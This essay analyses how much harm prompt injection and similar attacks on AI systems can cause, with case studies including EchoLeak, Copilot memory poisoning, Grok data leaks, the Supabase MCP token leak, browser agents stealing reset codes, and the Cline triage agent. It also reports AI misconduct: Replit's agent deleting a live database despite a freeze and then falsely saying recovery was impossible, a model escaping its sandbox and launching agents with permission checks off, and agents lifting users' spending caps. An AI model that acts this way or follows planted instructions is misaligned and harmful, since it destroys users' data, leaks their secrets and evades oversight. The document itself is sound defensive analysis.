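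Giving the agent the right facts about who is asking, and under what authority, doesn't fully solve the problem. An email might urge it to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday. That would be a good reason if true, but the agent may have no evidence either way when it has to decide. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian conclude that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests.

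The argument is informal and assumes the agent can't check what it reads. If the agent can look up the approval in a finance system that outsiders can't edit, a false statement in an email will no longer deceive it. The argument also allows for strict rules where refusing a legitimate request does little harm. For example, a company may be willing to have staff delete databases by hand, even if its agent then refuses some legitimate requests.

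Recent results suggest that models might eventually become very hard to fool. The Decoder reported that attackers had no success against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. This is strong evidence that models have improved, but it doesn't show that they are immune. If the scenarios were a random sample of real situations, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with attackers being able to beat about 2% of situations. The same model also failed in 13 of the 40 coding scenarios that Anthropic tested. The argument holds even if some models rarely fail, as long as a designer can't rule failure out. For a system that one mistake could ruin, the evidence is nowhere near enough to rule it out.

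Deployment affects how often attacks hijack a model, as well as how much damage they do. VentureBeat compared two settings for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning and no safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% on one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th.

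### A deleted database and no attacker

If permissions determine how much damage a mistake can do, similar damage should be possible without an attacker. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had been using the agent to build an application by describing what he wanted in ordinary language. SaaStr reported losing 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

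Lemkin had declared a freeze, during which nothing was supposed to change, and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The freeze and the warnings were only text in the model's input. According to SaaStr, Replit's platform had no way to enforce a freeze. The application also used one database for both development and live data, which Lemkin's team hadn't realized. When some queries came back empty, the agent issued destructive commands and the database executed them.

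Fortune (2025) reported that the agent, when questioned, described itself as having panicked. The model generated that explanation afterward, so it is poor evidence of why the error happened. It is much easier to establish that the agent had permission to access and delete live data, and that no software blocked it from doing so.

This case involved no adversarial input, but the later stages were the same as in an attack. The model erred, the system acted on the error, and the action did damage. The database would also have executed these commands if an outsider had planted text that led the agent to issue them.

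Lemkin recovered the data, so the damage was temporary. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an apparently worse case, in which an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished season of television, erasing months of work and leaving the show unable to air. Both agents could destroy live work, so much of the difference in severity came from whether people could recover it.

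Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells products for securing AI systems, and without a figure for how often people use agents, the count can't show how often agents cause damage. The cases do support the narrower point that harm doesn't require malice.

Malice can still make the outcome much worse. One of the five tasks in CAISI's test had the agent email the user's five largest files to a stranger, delete the originals and the sent message, and then send the user a ransom demand. An accident is unlikely to combine theft, concealment and extortion. In the Replit case, nobody was trying to destroy the backups or profit from the loss. Permissions limit how much damage is possible, and an attacker tries to do as much of it as they can, whereas an accident may do far less.

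Replit's fixes dealt mainly with permissions and recovery. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better tools for undoing changes, and a mode that let users plan with the agent without letting it alter anything. According to Replit's current documentation, agent sessions connect to the development database, while the published application uses the live one. Replit's *Data recovery* page explains how to restore both databases.

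These changes would limit the damage from an attack as well as from an accident, though not completely. A user can still publish the agent's code to the live application, and hostile text could have influenced that code.

### Text that persuades people to act

The Replit agent also told Lemkin, falsely, that he couldn't restore the data, a mistake that required no access to the database. According to SaaStr's account, this nearly prevented the recovery. If he had believed the false statement and given up, it would have made a temporary loss permanent.

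This is a difficult case for the claim that a system can do only what its permissions allow. A model that can only write cannot restore or abandon a database, but its reader may be able to do either. Narisetty and colleagues classify harmful text from a chatbot as a content failure and a harmful act by an agent as an authorization failure. The distinction helps in choosing a defense, since software can block an unauthorized payment more easily than it can recognize bad advice. But it is a poor guide to severity, because a false statement to a company's treasurer could do more harm than an unauthorized email to a colleague.

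The argument also covers this case if we count the reader as part of the system. The reader's power to act then limits the damage. But a designer can't reduce that power by removing a tool from the model, and usually wouldn't want to reduce it, since people consult the model to make decisions. Protection has to come from the reader's doubts, an independent source, or a second person's approval.

It is uncertain how much a model can persuade people to act against their interests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a test in which a version of Mythos 5.1 trained only to be helpful ran simulated influence campaigns. Its score fell in the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to reveal differences between strong models and because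 the targets were simulated. The result is a reason not to assume that text is harmless, but it can't show how many real people would have changed their behavior.

### A more capable model with the same permissions

Permissions are also a poor guide to how skillfully a system will use them. Two of CAISI's other tasks were to send an innocuous email to a stranger and to send a personalized phishing message to everyone the user was meeting that day. Both require permission to send email, and the second also requires access to a calendar, which many email assistants already have. The tasks differ mostly in the attacker's goal and in how much they depend on the model's ability to carry out several steps and write convincingly.

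A weak model might lose track of the ransom task halfway through, while a stronger one with the same tools could finish it. An operator who replaces a model with a more capable one may therefore make a typical hijack more severe without changing any permissions.

David C's rule, to imagine the attacker using the tools directly, addresses much of this problem. A skilled human criminal with access to the mailbox could already send the phishing messages, so a designer who planned for that person has also planned for a capable model. Better models bring the typical hijack closer to the worst case without making the worst case much worse. They may still work faster than a person could, which leaves less time to intervene.

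The rule is less reliable if the model can get around its restrictions. During external testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running programs, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic also found cases in which the model started other agents with their permission checks turned off. These and other attempts to get around controls occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task.

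No attacker caused these incidents, but a hijacked model would have the same skills. The claim about permissions is therefore true only of restrictions that the software enforces. An agent may be able to do much more than it is supposed to, and the gap may widen when the operator installs a better model.

### One model in thousands of products

Limiting the damage from one product doesn't limit the total across all the products that share its model. Anthropic warns that one planted text can compromise any agent that reads it. Suppose 5,000 companies use the same model, and each has limited its possible loss to $10,000, which it might reasonably consider tolerable. If the same text works against all of them on the same day, together they could lose $50 million.

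The permissions companies grant still matter, since halving every limit would halve the total possible damage. But no single company can see or control that total, which depends on how many others use the model and how similar their systems are. Differences in tools, instructions and checks would probably stop the adversarial text from working everywhere. The risk of simultaneous failure is greatest where companies have bought the same ready-made agent and kept its default settings.

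A company can restrict its own agent, but only the model's developer can correct a weakness in the model for everyone who uses it. The developer therefore has a responsibility to fix such weaknesses, even when companies deploy the model carefully. An update that introduces a new weakness can spread just as widely as a fix.

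## Systems that only produce outputs

Developers also put the same models into products that can't send email, delete data or steer anything. In these output-only systems, an adversarial input causes harm when someone relies on the output, and the person harmed is often someone else.

### Filters

A filter's output is usually a label, such as "safe" or "blocked". When a filter labels spam as safe, mail software delivers it, and the recipient opens it partly because it reached the inbox. By evading the filter, the sender also misleads the recipient, who may lose a few seconds to an advertisement or their savings to a convincing fraud.

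Malware that gets past an antivirus program can harm many people, including the computer's owner and everyone whose data is on the machine. In 2019 the security firm Skylight Cyber reported that making the same change to many different malicious files got an antivirus product made by Cylance to accept most of them. The changed files still worked as malware, so a single discovery about the model put all of the product's customers at risk from existing malware.

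When a filter misses a banned image, the person harmed may never have relied on the filter. If someone posts an intimate photograph without consent and the site's filter misses it, the site's operator is deceived, but viewers can see what the picture shows. The harm falls on the person in the photograph, who may not know that the site has a filter.

Attackers can also try to get harmless material blocked, such as a competitor's newsletter. These errors are harder to catch because the people who would have complained never receive the message.

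### Medical images

The best-known argument about attacks on medical AI concerns financial incentives. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues pointed out in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (*Science*, 2019) that doctors and hospitals in the United States often earn more when they diagnose more or do more procedures. Suppose an insurer pays for the removal of a mole only if a classifier confirms that the mole looks malignant. A dermatologist could slightly alter the photograph before submitting it so that the classifier gives that result. The insurer would then pay for the operation, and its other customers would share the cost through their premiums. The patient may be left with a scar from the removal of a harmless mole.

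The technical part of the argument came from experiments the group had released the year before, in which they attacked classifiers for diabetic eye disease, collapsed lungs and skin cancer. With full access to the models, they reduced the accuracy of all three to zero by making small changes to the images.

Finlayson and colleagues described an incentive rather than a crime they had observed. A dishonest clinic also has easier options, such as submitting another patient's photograph or billing for a procedure it never did. Among other safeguards, the researchers proposed computing a digital fingerprint of each image when it is taken, so that an insurer could detect any later change. This would expose an altered file but not a genuine photograph of the wrong patient.

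In *Understanding adversarial attacks on deep learning based medical image analysis systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2021) found that medical classifiers were even easier to mislead than classifiers of everyday photographs, but that the altered images were also easy to detect. Given one altered and one clean image, simple detectors ranked the altered one as more suspicious over 98% of the time. As with other detectors, an attacker who knows about them may be able to make altered images that evade them.

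A radiologist who looks at the image is another possible safeguard. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety under attacks of adversarial images*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) altered mammograms to mislead a diagnostic model. The model changed its answer on 69.1% of the cases it had originally got right. Five breast radiologists looked for signs of tampering and individually spotted between 29% and 71% of the altered images. Radiologists in a busy clinic would probably catch fewer, since those in the study knew what they were looking for.

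Newer medical tools that accept both images and text can also be attacked through instructions written into the images. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (2025), Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues tested four general-purpose models on medical images that contained such instructions, some of them too faint for a person to notice. All four could be led to overlook a visible tumor. That error harms the patient, and a billing motive would not explain it. An attacker would have to want to hurt the patient or discredit the hospital, which is probably a much rarer motive than money.

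### Summaries

People ask for a summary so that they don't have to read the original, so they are unlikely to notice when the summary misrepresents it. This deceives the reader, but whether it also harms them depends on whether they are making a decision for themselves or for someone else.

A misleading summary can also target particular readers. Grok, xAI's assistant, used to receive each user's name, account handle and location along with the developer's instructions. Willison, in *security probllms in xais grok*, quotes demonstrations from 2024 in which planted text made Grok give false answers only to certain readers. One told a single named user that the service was unavailable, and another replaced the name of a German city with "Seattle" for readers in the United States. The false answers were harmless, but the targeting is a serious problem because a colleague who checks the same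 page for the victim will get a correct summary.

Summarizing a malicious page can also affect the user's later conversations. *CoSnitch* (2026), by the data security company Varonis, describes a set of flaws in Copilot Personal, Microsoft's assistant for individual users. When a user asked Copilot to summarize a page the researchers had prepared, it returned a normal-looking summary and also saved the researchers' text in its memory, which it consults in every later conversation. The text stayed there until the user found it in the settings and deleted it, even if they changed their password or replaced their device.

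In one of Varonis' demonstrations, the altered memory led Copilot to say that a known software vulnerability posed no risk. A network administrator who believed this might leave the vulnerability open, and the administrator's employer would bear the harm. Asking Copilot again wouldn't help, since the same memory would affect the second answer.

### Screening tools

A screening model evaluates documents whose authors want a particular result. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that 17 research papers posted online before peer review contained instructions telling AI tools to review them favorably. The authors, who came from 14 institutions in eight countries, had hidden the instructions from human readers with white text or tiny type.

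Hidden text in a paper deceives a reviewer who gives the paper to a model and passes on the result, and then an editor who takes the review for an expert's opinion. It does little harm to either of them, and mainly harms researchers whose better papers lose a place and readers who trust the journal or conference. A job applicant who hides a line in a CV similarly harms the other applicants.

One professor involved defended the practice as a way to catch lazy reviewers who use AI against the rules. That defense would be more convincing if the hidden text had asked for something harmless that would reveal a machine-written review, such as an unusual word. An instruction to praise the paper helps its authors and gives the editor no sign that anyone used AI. The organizers of the International Conference on Machine Learning took this view in July 2025, when they said that hiding prompts to win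 a favorable review is scientific misconduct.

The effect of the hidden text is less clear. In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, Keuper (2025) had models review papers submitted to a 2024 conference. Simple injections raised the acceptance rate to as much as 100%, but many of the models recommended accepting more than 95% of papers without any injection. An author can gain little by cheating when the reviewer accepts almost everything, and an editor who relies on such a reviewer already has a bad process. The attack would matter more with a stricter model, whose recommendations an editor would have better reason to trust.

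### What raises severity without a tool

Microsoft gives a manipulated answer a higher severity if other users see it or if it informs decisions about them, according to Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*. The number of readers and the importance of the decision are both part of a rough estimate of the loss:

$$\text{expected loss} = n \times r \times (1-s) \times L$$

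Here n is the number of people who see the false output and r is the share who would act on it. Of those, a share s consult another source in time and stop. L is the average loss per person who acts on it.

A false output can do more harm by reaching one reader with a large decision to make than by reaching thousands with small ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 people read a false summary of a product recall. If 5% would act on it, half of those check first, and the rest lose $200 each, the expected loss is $50,000. If a single treasurer reads a false summary of a supplier's new bank details, nobody checks it, and there is a 50% chance that the treasurer pays $2 million to the wrong account, the expected loss is $1 million.

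A large audience can also limit the damage, because someone may notice and report the error. If each reader independently has a 1% chance of noticing, the chance that at least one of 500 notices is over 99%. This protection disappears when an attack changes the answer only for chosen readers, as in the Grok demonstrations.

Automatic acceptance raises r. The clearest case is software that rejects every applicant below a threshold, but people can also accept outputs almost automatically. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group fell from 82% to about 45%.

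The wrong suggestions in that experiment would have looked the same to a radiologist if an attacker had caused them. The result is a reason to doubt designs that treat a human reader as a full safeguard. A person who forms an opinion before seeing the model's answer provides a more independent check than one who is asked to approve that answer.

A second source is also more useful if it is independent of the first. A second assistant that reads the same hostile page may make the same mistake. The original document is a good check on a summary if hidden text is the only thing wrong with the document, but many readers won't open it. For some outputs, people have nothing to compare against. A job applicant rejected by a model usually can't see the score, and the recruiter never meets the applicant.

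### When displaying an answer sends data

An answer on a screen can sometimes have an effect before a person acts on it, contrary to what this section has assumed so far. To display an image from the web, a browser contacts the server named in the image's address, and that address can contain extra text. If a model writes the address, the extra text can include something the model has just read. The server's owner then receives it, even if the user ignores the answer. A link can send text in the same way, but the user normally has to click it.

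Grok had a leak of this kind in 2024. Embrace The Red's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* reports that the flaw exposed users' chat messages and internet addresses to an outside server, and that exploiting it worked on the first try with three volunteers. xAI closed the report, saying the flaw had no practical impact.

In his post on *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, Willison writes that a system can leak data when it has access to private data, reads text from an attacker and has some way to send data out, a combination he calls the lethal trifecta. An assistant that reads a user's mail has the first two by design, and displaying an outside image can supply the third.

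### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that companies give to their employees. To answer a question, Copilot searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats, and gives the relevant material to a language model. Only employees can use Copilot, but anyone can email an employee, and Copilot may pass that email to the model.

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes a flaw in Copilot found by researchers at Aim Labs, part of a company that sells protection for AI systems. An attacker only had to send an employee an email. The employee didn't need to open it or click on anything. Later, when the employee asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with legitimate documents, and the model would follow the instructions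 in it. Its answer then included an image address containing private information, and the employee's browser sent that information out by trying to load the image.

The attack could expose anything in the model's input at that moment, including the conversation so far, any emails, files or chats that Copilot had retrieved, and details such as the names of the user and the organization. It didn't expose the whole mailbox at once, since Copilot retrieves only what seems relevant to a question. But the attacker could use the email's text to request the most sensitive item available, and could send the email to every employee. The US cybersecurity agency CISA judged that attackers could automate the attack, according to the official record of the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, reproduced by GCVE (2025).

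Microsoft had several safeguards against this, and all of them failed. A filter meant to catch injected instructions let the email through. Ravia attributes this partly to a shortage of realistic examples for training such filters. Copilot was supposed to remove outside links and images from its answers but missed some. The browser loaded images only from approved sites, but the researchers found an approved Microsoft service that would forward the request. Copilot normally cites the documents behind an answer, but instructions in the email made it leave out the citation, so the employee had no easy way to trace what had happened.

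Nobody is known to have suffered a loss. Ravia says Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. A copy of Microsoft's advisory in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) marks the flaw as not exploited, and CISA also recorded no exploitation. This is fairly good evidence, because Microsoft runs the service and could look for signs of an attack. But it is weaker than similar evidence about a deleted database would be, because people whose data is copied still have it and may never find out.

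Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Its advisory, published on June 11, rated the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Ravia knew of no setting that customers could have changed beforehand to prevent the attack.

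Ravia called EchoLeak the first attack of its kind on a major AI product that needed no particular action from the user. Willison described it as an extended version of leaks that researchers had already shown in a dozen products. Both descriptions can be right, because many of the earlier attacks needed the user to click a link or point the assistant at a hostile page, whereas EchoLeak needed only an ordinary question. Needing less from the user makes an attack much more likely to reach its target, even if the data at risk is the same.

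The fix closed the route that Aim Labs had reported. In December 2026 the same team, now part of Cato Networks, described three more flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot under the name ReLeak. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, explains that each attack began with an unread email and sent data out in a different way. One used an image that Microsoft's Bing fetched. Another used a document that Copilot had saved, and the data left when Microsoft's background software processed the file. The third used Copilot's ability to run code.

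That code ran in an environment documented as having no outside connection, but AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) notes that the block didn't hold. Microsoft fixed the three flaws between September 17 and November 15, less than four months after the first report, and Cato knows of no attack that used them.

### Copilot and Grok in August 2026

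The flaws that Varonis found in Copilot Personal could also leak data. If a user clicked an attacker's link, Copilot could search the mail, files and calendar the user had connected to it and send the results to an outside server. In one test it retrieved an email containing a password. Closing the page immediately didn't stop the attack. To monitoring software, the outgoing request looked like Copilot opening a web page, which is routine.

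Varonis reported the flaws in December 2025, and Microsoft released the fixes on August 18, 2026. Varonis has seen no evidence that anyone exploited the flaws, but anyone else who found them during those eight months could have. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) attributes that week's Copilot leak to the company version. But Varonis identifies the affected product as Copilot Personal, and the United Nations University (UNU) says these flaws didn't affect the company version.

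Two days later, the security company Adversa AI published a similar finding about Grok. According to its *Grok chat history leak* (2026), a user who asked Grok to summarize a hostile page could leak chat data without clicking anything or seeing a warning. The company's headline refers to leaked chat histories, but Gridinsoft's *Grok Cryptographic Context Injection Could Leak Chat History* describes the demonstrated leak more narrowly, as the user's name, rough location, subscription tier and prompts from the current conversation. It also stresses that this was a controlled demonstration and not a known breach.

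Adversa AI had reported the problem to xAI in June and could still reproduce it on August 19. It also tried the technique on Google's Gemini by typing the input directly, and the model produced content it normally refuses. The same technique caused a privacy leak in Grok, which could open web addresses while it held a user's data.

Grok only needed to be able to open web pages for this to happen, not to send messages. Anthropic had tried to prevent such leaks in its Claude assistant by limiting its web tool to addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned. But the researcher Ayush Paul found a gap in the design, according to Willison's post *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*.

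### A test for output-only systems

One can test whether a system is output-only by imagining that an attacker writes everything the model produces, including any requests it makes while preparing an answer. The system is output-only if nothing outside the screen changes until a person has read the output and decided to act. This test is more reliable than judging by the product's name or a list of its tools.

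A developer can test whether a system only produces outputs by replacing the model with a program that returns text chosen by a tester, then watching for outgoing network requests, new or changed files, changes to the assistant's memory, and other software that reads the output. Since the model isn't involved, the result doesn't depend on how well it resists attack.

| System | What happens before a person decides | Result |
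|---|---|---|
| Summary displayed as plain text, with no memory | Nothing | Output-only |
| CV scores that a recruiter reads | Nothing | Output-only |
| CV scores with an automatic cutoff | Software rejects applicants | Acts |
| Spam filter | Mail software delivers or blocks a message | Acts, with only two possible effects |
| Assistant that displays outside images | The user's device contacts a server | Acts |
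| Assistant that opens web pages | A request leaves for an outside server | Acts |
| Assistant with lasting memory | Later answers change | Acts |

The spam filter fails the strict test because mail software acts on its label without a person's approval. It still belongs with the other cases here because its label can only cause a message to be delivered or blocked, and can't contain a password or name a server. A system that fails the test therefore needs a further check of how many different effects its output can have and how bad the worst one is.

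A user who finds a false memory can delete it, but UT Austin's lecture slides *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta* point out that recovery tools can't restore privacy. If an assistant reads private data, a single outgoing request can cause permanent harm. Displaying an image can send such a request, so the developer should treat image display with as much care as permission to send mail.

The result applies only to the version tested. According to Faisal, Copilot's abilities to display images, save files and run code each became a new way for data to leave. A developer who adds such a feature has to repeat the test, even if the model and its permissions stay the same.

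## Agents with tools, accounts and databases

People use agents so that they don't have to approve each step. A bookkeeper who asks an agent to go through the week's invoices doesn't want to confirm every file it opens. The agent's output therefore takes effect before anyone reads it, and an attacker who influences that output can act through the bookkeeper's accounts.

### From text to tool call

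An agent works in a loop. The model produces a tool call, a program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and this repeats until the model gives a final reply. In a long task, most of what the model reads may come from tools rather than the user.

Suppose the bookkeeper asks for a list of invoices due this week. The agent's first call reads a shared folder, and the text of every invoice enters the model's input. The sender of one invoice, who has no access to the company's accounting software, has added a passage that presents changing a supplier's bank details as a normal step in preparing the list.

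If the attack works, the model treats the passage as part of its task. The security company Zenity calls this intent collision, which The Decoder explains as a failure to distinguish the user's request from instructions an attacker has planted. The model can still do what the user asked. It can prepare a correct list and also change the bank details, so the bookkeeper gets the list and has no reason to look further.

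To change the details, the model produces a call to the function that edits supplier records. The program attaches the access key that the bookkeeper gave the agent during setup and sends the request to the accounting software. The software checks that the bookkeeper is allowed to edit supplier records, then makes the change. Its log shows the bookkeeper's account as the source.

All the conventional software in this example worked as intended, so updating the accounting package wouldn't help. The attack fails only if the model ignores the passage or if something between the model and the supplier records blocks the call.

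### The confused deputy

An office print server can be a confused deputy. The server may have permission to open every file on the network. If an employee who can't open the payroll file asks the server to print it, and the server checks only its own permission, it prints the file. Programmers can prevent this by having the server check whether the employee may open the file.

This fix requires knowing who made a request. In the invoice example, the accounting software receives a request in the bookkeeper's name, which doesn't identify the person who wrote the invoice. Only the model has processed both the bookkeeper's request and the invoice, and it can't reliably track which one led to a given action. David C therefore considers language models harder to secure than an ordinary confused deputy.

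This is also why he objects to treating prompt injection as a new form of SQL injection. He had noticed that many experienced web security specialists assumed the two were alike, which could lead them to expect an equally complete fix. Training models to favor some instructions and marking untrusted text only make an attack less likely to work. Blocking known phrases is especially weak because an attacker can reword them.

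SQL injection can also be extremely severe, since it may let an attacker copy or alter an entire database. David C's suggestion that prompt injection may be worse is therefore more convincing if "worse" means harder to fix than if it means more damaging in a single attack.

He also warns that the history of SQL injection could repeat. Attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on SQL databases but few had protected them. A decade of breaches led to safer defaults, and the flaw is now rare in websites. Companies are adding language models to their applications in much the same way. The later improvement in security may not repeat, though, because the safer defaults relied on a fix that worked every time.

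David C recommends a rule that came out of a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. After reading a stranger's invoice, an agent could do only what the stranger may do, so it couldn't edit supplier records. It also couldn't pay the invoice, so the rule is very limiting when one agent does the whole job.

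### What each permission allows

The damage from a hijacked agent depends on which tools it has and how much of their work people can reverse.

| Permission | What a hijacked agent can do | Whether people can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Read private data | Bring the data into the model's input, where a later call can use it | There is nothing to undo until someone else receives the data |
| Send data out | Give files to a stranger, or deceive other people in the user's name | Nobody can take back what a stranger has read |
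| Change or delete records | Destroy work, or leave false records for people to rely on | A separate backup can restore the data |
| Spend money | Buy goods or transfer funds | A shop may cancel an order, but a cryptocurrency transfer is usually final |
| Run code | Anything the machine and its stored keys allow | This depends on what the code reached |

A small change to a record can do more harm than a deletion. If an agent deletes the supplier list, somebody will notice when they next try to pay a bill and can restore the list from a backup. If it changes one supplier's bank account number, the company may not notice until the supplier complains about missing payments, and restoring the list won't recover the money.

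Permissions can also combine to give an agent more power than each gives alone. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* describes Zenity's tests of Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. The attacker asked Slack or X to send the victim a login or password reset code, and the agent read the code in the victim's mail and sent it to the attacker. An agent that can read someone's mail and contact outsiders can therefore give an attacker control of every account that sends recovery codes to that mailbox.

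An attack can harm people who have never used the agent. In another of Zenity's demonstrations, ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, read a user's WhatsApp contact list and sent a phishing message to everyone on it. The contacts would have had more reason to trust the message because it came from a friend's real account.

Zenity also got Atlas to fill a shopping cart on Amazon and change the delivery address to the attacker's. A restriction stopped Atlas from pressing the final purchase button, so it prompted Amazon's own AI assistant to place the order. A limit on purchases themselves, set by Amazon or the user's bank, would have covered both ways of buying.

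A spending limit also has to be outside the agent's control. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) describes tests by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale in which nine of ten leading models bypassed users' policies and lifted users' spending caps. If a bank enforces the cap instead, it will refuse any payment above it, whatever the model outputs.

A daily spending cap limits how much an attacker can take each day, but the total loss also depends on how long the attack goes unnoticed. If a bank limits an agent's card to $200 a day and the owner checks the statement every 30 days, an attacker who hijacks the agent can spend up to $6,000 between checks. Checking every week would reduce the maximum to $1,400.

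Permission to run code is the hardest permission to assess because it can include all the others. A program may be able to read any file on the machine, use any password stored there and contact other computers. In that case, knowing which tools the operator gave the agent is little help in predicting what an attacker could make the agent do.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that an agent is open to data theft if it can access private data, reads text that may contain an attacker's instructions, and can send data out. This combination, the lethal trifecta, was behind EchoLeak. Removing any one of the three conditions prevents this kind of theft, even if the model is still easy to fool.

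Willison lists 14 products in which people demonstrated such attacks between April 2023 and February 2025, including some from OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Anthropic. He adds three more from the weeks before he wrote. The vendors fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data left the product. The other two conditions are harder to remove because the product often depends on them.

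Vendors can't prevent unsafe combinations of tools when users assemble their own agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to models, lets people combine tools from different makers. One tool may read private files, another may fetch public web pages, and a third may send messages. Each can be reasonable by itself, but no single vendor is responsible for the combination. Willison advises these users to avoid combining all three.

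Willison's test is about data theft, however, and an agent can pass it and still do serious damage. Suppose a charity uses an agent to organize an archive of photographs it has already published. The agent has no access to secrets and can't send anything out, but it reads captions that visitors submit and can delete files. It meets only one of Willison's three conditions, yet a caption containing malicious instructions could lead it to erase the archive. If the charity has no separate copy, the loss is permanent.

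For an attacker to destroy something people need, the agent only has to read the attacker's text and be able to change that thing. Closing the routes by which data can leave would not protect the archive. David C's rule, to imagine that the attacker has direct access to the tools, identifies this danger because nobody would give a stranger the delete function. Designers should use both his rule and Willison's, since only Willison's shows which permission to remove to prevent a leak.

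The three conditions can also be hard to recognize. A way to send data out may look like an ordinary part of the agent's work, as it did in a demonstration involving a database.

### A database assistant

Supabase hosts databases for software developers. Its MCP server is a program that gives an AI agent tools for using such a database. The post *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, July 2025) describes how researchers at General Analysis showed that the server could expose private data.

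In one scenario, a developer asks the agent in Cursor, an AI code editor, to list the latest support tickets. Customers write these tickets, and one contains planted instructions. The instructions can lead the agent to copy secret access tokens from a private table into a new message on the same ticket, where the customer who wrote the ticket can read them. The agent can leak the tokens just by adding a row to the database, without sending an email or opening a web page.

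Applications that store many customers' records together often use row-level security, a set of database rules that shows each customer only their own rows. The agent in the demonstration connected through a role that was exempt from these rules. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) replies that MCP doesn't bypass row-level security, but acknowledges that the server had higher privileges in this case. These points are compatible, because the rules still applied to the customer, who got around them by using an exempt agent.

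The consequences depend on whether the agent can write to the database and whose rows it can access. The table covers the case where the attacker is a customer who has planted text in a ticket.

| Access | Only the attacker's own rows | Every customer's rows |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The attacker learns little or nothing new | The agent can read other customers' data but needs another tool to send it out |
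| Read and write | The attacker can damage only their own records | The agent can copy, alter or delete anyone's records |

The demonstration had the most dangerous combination. Read-only access would have stopped this leak by preventing the agent from writing to the ticket, and it would have protected the database from deletion. But the agent could still have read the tokens, and because coding agents often have other tools that can reach the internet, the data might have leaked another way. Supabase considers prompt injection the main concern even in read-only mode.

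Limiting the agent to one customer's rows would have protected the other customers more reliably. But a developer who asks for the latest tickets wants to see every customer's, so this limit would have made the agent useless for the task.

The researchers didn't steal any real customer's data. Supabase said in September 2025 that there had been no reported leak from any of its customers through MCP. But a leak could go unnoticed, because the queries in such an attack would come from the developer's own agent and might not look unusual.

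Supabase had no single flaw to correct. It had added warnings to query results telling the model not to follow commands in the results, and had tested these warnings on weaker models that are easier to fool. It had also tried using models to detect dangerous text. Supabase concluded that these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it, and advised developers never to connect an agent directly to live customer data.

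The post's author first wanted to dispute the researchers' setup, which no security team would have approved. He then accepted that many people who build software with AI have no security team and work directly on their live database. SaaStr was in the same situation when Replit's agent deleted its data, so the setup was realistic, though careless.

Supabase now recommends read-only access to a single project, and the connection addresses in its dashboard include both limits. In read-only mode, the server runs queries as a database user that can't write, so the limit doesn't depend on the model's behavior. But a developer can leave out both limits, as the sample configuration in Supabase's code repository does, which gives the agent write access to every project in the account. Limiting an agent to one project also doesn't separate an application's customers from each other, because a project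 contains the whole application.

Supabase has also added a confirmation step before some destructive commands, but warns that this doesn't guarantee that a person reviews them, because some programs can confirm automatically.

### A coding agent that reached other people's software

An attack on Cline, which makes an AI coding agent, reached computers far outside the system where it began. On December 21, 2025, Cline's developers set up a separate agent, based on Anthropic's Claude, to sort the problem reports people filed on GitHub, the site that hosts Cline's code. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent could run commands on the machine it ran on. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) says this was equivalent to letting every GitHub user run commands on that machine.

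The agent could read the code on GitHub and edit problem reports, but it couldn't change the code. However, it shared temporary storage with an automated job that built new releases each night and had access to the keys for publishing them. An attacker who took over the agent could use the shared storage to take over the nightly job and steal the keys. A designer who applied Willison's test only to the agent's listed permissions would have missed this risk.

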